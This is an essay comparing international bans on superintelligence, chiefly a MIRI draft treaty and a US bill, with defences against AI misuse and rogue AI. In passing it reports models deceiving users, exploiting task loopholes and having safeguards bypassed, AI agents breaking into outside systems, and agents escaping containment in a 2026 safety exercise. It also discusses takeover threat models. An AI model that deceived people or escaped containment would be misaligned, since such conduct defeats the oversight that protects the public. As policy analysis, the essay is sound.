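# International agreements or defence against harmful AI: where work on AI risk should aim

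## The two goals and the threats they address

Advanced AI may bring large benefits, but it may also help terrorists build weapons or lead to systems that nobody can switch off. People who want to reduce these risks disagree about what governments can achieve. Some want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, under which states stop dangerous AI development before it succeeds. Others expect such an agreement to fail or weaken over time, and want to detect and counter harmful AI once it exists. "Harmful AI" here means AI used by malicious people, or rogue AI, which is any AI system that acts outside human control, whatever the cause.

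The two goals can coexist, and many writers want some of both. But they compete for money, skilled people and political attention, and the better choice depends a good deal on the danger in question.

### Prevention by agreement, and defence

Prevention by agreement means that states accept and enforce binding limits so that nobody builds dangerous AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superhuman AI, makes a typical proposal. Governments would require standard measurement and reporting of the computing power used to train and run AI models, and technical methods to verify the totals. Regulation would grow stricter with the level of risk. In the longer term, states would make international agreements out of both self-interest and common interest, as they do to control nuclear weapons. The essay argues for stopping before superhuman general AI exists because it considers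 such a system "inherently uncontrollable". If that is correct, people would have no chance to try again after a failure. The essay's idea of superhuman general AI is close to what others call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

Every plan of this kind depends on verification, the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

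Defence means detecting, resisting and recovering from harmful AI after it exists. Suppose that AI models will soon help a novice make a known pathogen. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists measures that governments could start on now: screening of synthetic DNA orders, broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better monitoring for outbreaks. These measures make an attack harder to carry out or less deadly. None of them acts on the AI model, and most involve no AI at all. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

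*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows more exactly where each goal applies by describing a chain of events: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Prevention by agreement acts on the first step, nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors) on the second, and defence on the rest. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to steal a company's secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details. It can train staff to spot such emails and restrict access to sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less.

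Bernardi and colleagues use "defence" only for the middle step of that example, but the wider sense covers all three. This wider sense includes resilience, a society's capacity to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it. They propose these measures to complement controls on AI development, not replace them.

### Compute, open-weight models and falling costs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It matters to this debate because it is physical, so governments can watch it. Toner notes that the clusters for training the most advanced models may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Few organisations can afford such a cluster, which leaves governments a small number of places to watch. Limits on training compute have a gap, though. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine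 Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, points out that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, without a large new training run.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Open release stimulates innovation, lets outsiders scrutinise the model and spreads economic power more widely, but it also weakens control. Bernardi and colleagues report that small teams with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that some developers publish models without any. Keeping weights private does not guarantee control either. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

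Toner's distinction between frontier capability and fixed capability is the most important one in the dispute. Frontier capability is whatever the most advanced AI systems can do at a given time, and reaching it takes more compute every year. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to make a known pathogen, and the cost of reaching it falls every year. Bernardi and colleagues give figures for one such level, that of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In 2020 the compute to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

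Toner explains the consequence with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb, in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but AI does. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

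Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Whether preparation succeeds depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a given technology helps attackers or defenders more. She is not optimistic about society's chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years.

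### Misuse, loss of control and the race between states

Misuse is harm caused by people, such as terrorists, criminals or a hostile government, using an AI system that does what they ask. New technologies have long given such people stronger tools, and societies have usually coped by adapting.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them and cannot easily be stopped. It can happen suddenly or, in the version that Bernardi and colleagues examine, gradually, as people leave more decisions to machines. Toner excludes this threat from her argument because, she says, nobody has experience with machines more capable than people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also separates loss of control from other risks. It argues that both social and technical measures can address malicious use, competitive pressure and careless organisations,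 while keeping AI under control is a problem inherent in the technology and needs proportionately more technical work.

A race between states can do damage even if every AI system obeys its operators and no criminal gets hold of one. Governments that fear falling behind may accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and a government that believes its rival is about to win may attack first. Eric Drexler described this danger in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about molecular technology. He thought that with advanced AI, a lag of a single day could be fatal, and that the Soviet Union might strike while it still could if it saw the West close to a breakthrough.

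The two goals do not fare equally well against these threats.

| Threat | What an agreement would have to achieve | What defence would have to achieve | Which goal looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Keep a fixed capability from a growing number of small actors, indefinitely | Prepare likely targets before the capability spreads | Defence, if the buffer is long enough |
| Loss of control | Stop the few leading developers in time, then hold the limit as costs fall | Find and stop an opponent that may be more capable than its pursuers | Agreement, if states can verify it |
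| Race between states | Give each state good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped too | Protect each state against a sudden attack by a rival | Agreement, though good defences could reduce the fear that drives the race |

The last column is a first estimate, and the entry for loss of control is the least certain. Toner's argument against nonproliferation does not apply to frontier systems, which only a few developers can build. But once a system capable of escaping control has been built, that level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, like any other fixed capability, and is no longer limited to the frontier. An agreement that begins with a handful of companies would therefore have to cover more and more actors, unless states also slowed the research that lowers costs.

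Mixing up the threats also harms the debate. Toner reports that when she presses people who argue for nonproliferation to stop terrorists, they often turn out to worry at least as much about an AI takeover. They also expect progress so fast that the restrictions would matter only briefly, but their audience hears a case for permanent and intrusive control of everyone's computers.

### The dispute from 1986 to 2015

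The argument is older than the systems it now concerns. Drexler wrote about machines that nobody had yet built: assemblers, which would construct objects from individual molecules, and replicators, which would copy themselves. He found a worldwide ban on nanotechnology and AI more promising than local bans, which would only let a more repressive state take the lead, but he judged it "almost impossible" to negotiate and enforce. Negotiators can define a ban on nuclear weapons, he argued, because the weapons require certain rare isotopes, whereas ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with its own medical, military or economic reward, and no step is a natural place to stop. Enforcement would also be harder. Inspectors can limit a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, but software is intangible, and the decisive advance might come from a hacker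 in a basement.

Drexler instead proposed active shields, automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop the shields through contests in sealed laboratories, with some trying to build threats and others trying to stop them. He argued by analogy that shields could work. Immune systems hold out against viruses, and police forces against criminals, because defenders have prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiled resources. He inferred from similar cases that AI systems could control other AI systems.

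The analogy depends on Drexler's expectation that a leading force, which he hoped would be an alliance of democracies, would gain an overwhelming advantage before any open arms race could start. The shields would then have to defend only against what an attacker could assemble in secret. He thought the outcome of a race between equals would be hard to predict. He also wanted the right kinds of agreement, along with selective delay, to buy time until the shields were ready.

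Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reached the opposite conclusion. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and because people could use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He thought Drexler's shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since it might attack the living world it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He also thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would create hazards at least as great as those they were meant to prevent.

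Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. He argued that people should limit development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons development, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. He thought verification would be difficult but not unsolvable. It would require inspecting physical sites and online activity on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to be willing to report violations even if they suffered for it.

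Joy himself held that verification becomes more difficult as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and he conceded that the new technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses. Drexler objected to a ban for the same reason. Frontier AI now needs large amounts of compute, which gives inspectors something physical to count. This supplies part of what both men found missing, but only for systems near the frontier.

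The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise + Peril* (2000), shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that if governments abandoned whole fields, the work would go underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. He also argued that this would do too much harm to the sick and to any economy that held back. He did accept narrow or "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Otherwise he relied on regulators, surveillance by law enforcement and technical "immune" responses. Later, in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he called the technologies unstoppable and said there was no alternative to racing to develop defences and standards.

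Kurzweil used computer viruses as his test case. He estimated that the damage they do is less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of the computers and networks that carry them, but gave no source. To the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, he replied with a prediction that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. A low average loss from many small attacks is weak evidence about a single attack from which recovery is impossible, which is the case Joy had in mind.

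Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Brown and Duguid, in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), objected to the tunnel vision of technological prophecy, which exaggerates threats and understates solutions because it leaves out how society tempers a technology as it develops.

By 2015 the discussion had moved from replicators to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the proposals and sorted them into action by society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within. The proposals for society ranged from ignoring the issue to regulation to a complete ban. The survey is mainly about loss of control, where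 AGIs act in ways their creators did not intend, whereas Joy and Kurzweil had argued largely about deliberate attacks and runaway replication.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) draws on the survey to assess one societal measure, boards that would review risky AI research. These boards would have to judge correctly which projects are dangerous, and they might miss projects run in secret. Drexler raised both problems thirty years earlier.

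### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of this history, dangerous AI was hypothetical and nobody had to choose between the two goals. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, so both defence and agreement became matters for governments to act on. *The Closing Window*, published that August, warns that governments may later decide the risks warrant major restrictions and find that they can no longer impose them, which is a reason not to postpone the choice. The paper proposes restraining systems that can directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop such systems, or be modified to do either. It concludes that a successful regime most likely has to prevent their training. Defenders also have limited time, because the falling costs that put more developers beyond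 a treaty's reach also shorten the adaptation buffer.

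## The case for an international ban on dangerous AI development

Supporters of a ban argue that companies may build superintelligence soon, that nobody can yet ensure it would stay under human control, and that nobody could stop it if it escaped. They conclude that governments must keep anyone from building it, and that governments can do so as long as the work needs large, visible stocks of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and includes a draft treaty. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published *The Closing Window*.

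### The argument and who disputes it

The claim about timing depends mainly on AI systems taking over AI research. Each generation of systems could then help to build the next, and substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for this takeover of research range from 2028 to 2033. Some executives agree. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is arriving and that people could lose control of it. It also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and instead fears the people who control AI. Most advocates of defence need not rule out superintelligence. A treaty would take years to negotiate, so this step of the argument requires only a real possibility that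 superintelligence will arrive soon.

The claim about control starts from how developers make AI models. They use an automated training process to set billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why a model made a choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has so far failed at easier tasks than controlling a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get around the safeguards of leading models, and that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts. This is good evidence that current training is unreliable, but weaker evidence that a much more capable system would try to take power.

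AI companies plan instead to let early AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because systems capable enough to solve the problem may not be safe to use. They accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

Supporters of defence disagree mainly with the next step in the argument, that nobody could stop an escaped superintelligence. Drexler expected AI systems to be able to control other AI systems, and anyone who shares that view can hope to contain a rogue one. Scher and colleagues think that sufficiently capable AI could permanently disempower humanity. They distinguish this from harm in which AI remains a tool, such as a biological attack, a war or mass surveillance, and say that humanity can probably survive such harm. Their case for a ban therefore depends on the risk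 of losing control of AI, although they expect a halt to reduce the other risks too.

The conclusion that governments must prevent superintelligence also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict measures to prevent disasters that are far less likely and far smaller. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions, since there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate. But the judgement does not depend on the exact number, because even a 1 per cent chance would be far above what regulators accept elsewhere.

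Scher and colleagues also list several drawbacks of a ban: people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. Whether a ban is worth these drawbacks depends on whether it would work, which is what supporters of defence doubt most. Drexler thought a worldwide ban almost impossible to enforce, and the falling costs that Toner describes suggest that the number of developers to watch will keep growing. Scher and colleagues accept that costs are falling and conclude that governments should act early, while frontier training still takes thousands of specialised chips.

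### Why defence might come too late

Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that societies usually cope with dangerous technologies by adapting. They expect AI to produce some weapons, perhaps biological ones, that are cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Other defences may be possible but come too late. Engineers may eventually secure all critical computer systems, for example, but AI that can attack those systems will probably arrive first. Superintelligence could also bring weapons that nobody has prepared for, such as advanced nanotechnology or new forms of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

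Much of this argument's force comes from the number of dangers. If defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of ten independent dangers, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten. But real dangers are not fully independent, since good monitoring for outbreaks helps against many pathogens at once, and a single failure need not be final. Biological and computer attacks are mostly misuse, which even people who make this argument think humanity can probably survive, so these examples support strong precautions more than a halt.

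The argument for a ban is stronger when the threat is a rogue superintelligence. If the first one escapes from its developer, the harm starts with the most advanced system, so there is no adaptation buffer (the time between a capability's first appearance and its wider spread). Defenders would have to prepare before anyone had seen such a system.

Advocates of defence can reply that weaker systems will misbehave first and show people what to prepare for. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were such a warning. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, lessons from weaker systems will help less than advocates of defence hope. Nobody can test their prediction without building the more capable systems.

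### What the MIRI draft would require

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, and they let the United States and China each check compliance independently because neither trusts the other.

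The coalition would limit training according to the total compute that a developer uses for a model:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval, and nobody monitors the training |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The agreement prohibits the training |

The upper limit is below what developers were using in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Negotiators could set different figures, and the coalition could change them later.

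The coalition would also find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside those facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower training threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone with 16 H100s could therefore train modest models in private, but could not quickly train a forbidden one with present methods.

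Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though this would be easier and new production will soon exceed the existing stock. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

People could keep using existing AI models, and developers could build specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars. The halt would leave general AI at roughly the level it had reached when the agreement took effect, so every delay in negotiations would raise that level. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could already cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Such controls would be more intrusive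 than those in the draft.

Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and impose sanctions if they did not. If a country or company kept working towards superintelligence, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Global coverage is essential to the proposal. By the proposal's estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but restrained no one else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

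The halt would have no fixed end and might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

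The draft leaves the chips in existence, which is a large concession to political reality. A state that broke openly with the agreement could seize the chips on its territory and start training at once. If members had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, the same state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft allows the shorter warning time so that people can keep using current AI, and it depends on the other members responding quickly. It also proposes introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures, on the grounds that there is no political will for the full version.

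### A coalition of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why two rivals would accept such burdens by comparing the agreement to a defensive military alliance. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Churchill's Britain sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. On this view, the United States and China would cooperate because each feared superintelligence more than the other country. This would require one of them to be fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other to take the possibility seriously.

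The comparison also suggests how to deal with countries that refuse to join. MIRI argues that threats will not deter some governments and companies, because the promise of unlimited wealth and power is too attractive. The coalition therefore has to make it impossible for anyone, signatory or not, to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. A country's refusal to join does not make the agreement pointless, because the coalition treats that country as an opponent to defeat. This approach works for countries that depend on imported chips, but not for the United States or China, since the coalition needs both to enforce its rules.

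MIRI admits that critics could say the threat is not clear, not external or not possible to defeat. The second objection matters most, because members of this coalition would have to stop their own companies from building what they fear, whereas Churchill could fight Hitler without closing British arms factories. The longest of the listed alliances, between the Nationalists and Communists, also lasted only ten years, while a halt might have to last for decades. And the list includes only rivals who united, so it cannot show how often rivals facing a common danger failed to do so.

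MIRI agrees with Toner that governments will struggle to contain dangerous AI if the frontier keeps advancing. Unlike nonproliferation, its proposal would stop the frontier from advancing for everyone, including the superpowers, so that no new capability would appear there and later become cheap. This answers Toner's concern only if research stops too, because better methods can produce new capabilities without more compute.

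### Campaigns and bills

Other supporters of a ban make less detailed proposals or start within one country. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that many scientists and public figures signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement contains no compute limits or inspection plan, so people who disagree about these can still sign it.

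ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, wants national laws as a first step towards an international agreement. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start a process for Britain to lead international negotiations. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, which is one proposed by an individual member rather than the government. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law.

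In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills. The earlier one, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (25 March 2026), would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Work could resume only after lawmakers enacted a broad AI law that expressly lifted the halt. The bill would limit growth in computing power, but companies could still train new models in their existing data centres. The MIRI draft does nearly the reverse, keeping the data centres and restricting their use.

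The later bill is much closer to a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement mentioned that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise in that attack.

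The sponsors have described their proposed ban in two slightly different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains". Both also cover systems that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The summary's wording could cover AI that merely equals people at many tasks. Even the press release's narrower wording covers more than the MIRI definition, which requires a superintelligence to be substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

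A definition based on capability is hard to apply in advance because nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it. A compute limit is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before training starts. The US bill tries to address this problem by pausing advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

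The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If models already lie to users, as Scher and colleagues say, a literal ban on the capacity to deceive would cover products now on sale. Tom's Guide says in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Much would depend on how the new department decided which systems the ban covered.

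People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose both their authorisation to operate and the assets involved. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that his government would only encourage superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

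Casar acknowledged that some critics object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead supports them, since a national ban alone would gain little time. Company leaders have set the same condition. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours trying to slow down if other countries do. Such promises commit them to little until somebody offers them an agreement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, proposes that companies stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates with China.

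### The ban on research

The restriction on research is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to define and enforce, but without it the compute limits would gradually lose their effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²², and developers could train it without seeking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven on its own. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

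A partly effective ban could still help. If it slowed progress enough that the compute requirement fell by a factor of only 1.2 each year, the same hundredfold drop would take about 25 years. That would require cutting the present rate of progress by about five-sixths, measured on a logarithmic scale. The limits on training would provide some of this slowdown, because researchers could no longer test new methods on very large models.

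The coalition would first have to define what it was banning. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, while allowing specialised AI. These categories overlap, because a method that trains a medical model more cheaply may do the same for a general one, even if its inventor cares only about medicine. Drexler made a similar objection in 1986, arguing that each small step towards AI brings its own reward. A rule would have to stop much ordinary computer science to avoid missing many of these advances. Scher and colleagues hope that the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but they concede that it may have to be fairly broad within it.

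The proposal relies for enforcement on the small number of people who can do the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would gather intelligence, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine training runs between the two compute thresholds, where an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This last check is promising because inspectors would look for the results of research and would not need to know what researchers think or write in private. It would miss a method that its inventors tested only below 10²² FLOP or kept for a secret project.

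AI systems that do research themselves would weaken the scheme. A government can keep track of ten thousand specialists, but it would have much more trouble watching every copy of a capable model, and the draft lets people keep running existing models. Wang expects forthcoming models to automate AI research, and the sponsors of the US bill say current ones already can. To the extent that they are right, a research ban must also restrict how people use AI, which is the more invasive control that MIRI hoped to avoid by acting early.

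Tracking scientists also gives governments a power that they could turn against critics. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That argument depends on somebody solving alignment, which they think is unlikely on the present course, so it should persuade people who are unsure about alignment more than those who share their pessimism.

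The ban could also make itself harder to lift. Lifting it would require years of success in alignment research, but researchers could not test their methods on more capable general models. Some of their discoveries would also make AI more capable, so the ban might cover them. Meanwhile, any progress made despite the ban would make a secret project cheaper. Scher and colleagues foresee that world leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that such a project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

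## The case for building defences against harmful AI

A treaty on AI fails if an important state refuses to join, cheats or later withdraws. A government can secure its power grid or stockpile protective equipment even if the United States or China refuses to cooperate, and the protection works against criminals, hostile states and companies that secretly break the rules. Defences would also be useful alongside a successful treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, lets people keep running existing models, so some misuse would continue.

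Defence also spreads the work and the protection over many people. Toner points out that local governments, start-ups, established companies and individuals can all contribute, so success does not depend on large-scale international coordination. If one hospital neglects its computer security, others can still be safe. Most of these measures, such as backup generators, also restrict nobody's freedom, though rules on synthetic DNA orders do burden suppliers and customers.

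Some defences need help from other countries. An outbreak that one country fails to notice can reach its neighbours, and police cannot easily arrest a hacker abroad. But a country that gets no cooperation still has its filters, generators and vaccines, while a treaty without China or the United States achieves very little.

### An attack on a power grid, step by step

Bernardi and colleagues divide protective measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt, defence (in their narrow sense) keeps it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage. One of their examples is AI-assisted terrorism against critical infrastructure. Electricity supplies are at risk even without AI, since state-backed hackers have already cut off power in Ukrainian cities.

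Suppose a small terrorist group uses an AI model to look for flaws in a grid operator's software. The framework assumes that the model exists and that the group has access to it. At the avoidance stage, monitoring may reveal the group before it acts, and agreements between countries to track and prosecute such groups raise the personal risk to their members. Terrorists may fear retaliation less than governments do, so monitoring probably matters more than the threat of punishment.

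If the group goes ahead, the operator may already have used AI to find and patch the flaw. A warning from another company that has seen the same method may also help the operator block the attack. If the power still fails, hospitals switch to backup supplies, engineers who have practised restarting the grid restore power, and compensation spreads the financial loss.

Several layers of defence can greatly reduce the expected damage even if none of them is close to perfect. To use invented numbers, if avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops four-fifths of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from each success, the expected damage falls to 5 per cent of what it would have been. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently and that people survive the attack well enough to recover. An attacker who disables the backup systems at the same time breaks the first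 assumption, and a rogue superintelligence might break both.

The layers of defence also need updating. Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. This can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

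Toner accepts most of the argument for nonproliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make very destructive attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences could not reliably stop them. She disagrees about the solution, and mainly criticises a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to lock down model weights, and developers to build safeguards into models, all to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. Because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling, Toner thinks these controls can only delay terrorists' access, and that the delay is worth little unless defenders use it.

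This is why Toner wants policy to focus on the adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide access, and she values the current lag of months or years before open equivalents of frontier models appear. They can also lengthen it by recognising dangers earlier through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, and Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that capability had begun. If such buffers last only a couple of years, much of this one has already passed.

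For computer security, Toner suggests a large programme to help infrastructure operators rework their practices, plans for recovery across the whole economy, and defensive software that uses the best available models before attackers can get anything similar. Some people go further and argue that defenders with the newest models will always be safe. Toner thinks having newer models helps to some extent in some cases. A better model could help design a vaccine against a virus that an older model helped create, but somebody would still have to manufacture and distribute the doses.

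She argues only that preparing during the buffer is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access for good. Preparation could still fail if infrastructure operators take too long to change, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### One chokepoint or many defences

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation more strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, describing it as a powerful tool that people can keep under control and whose economic effects will take decades to arrive. They argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts that the model does not have.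 The same persuasive email could be an advertisement or the start of a fraud, so a model that refuses to write it to avoid helping criminals will also fail honest customers. Email filters and browser protections avoid much of this problem because they work where the attack takes place.

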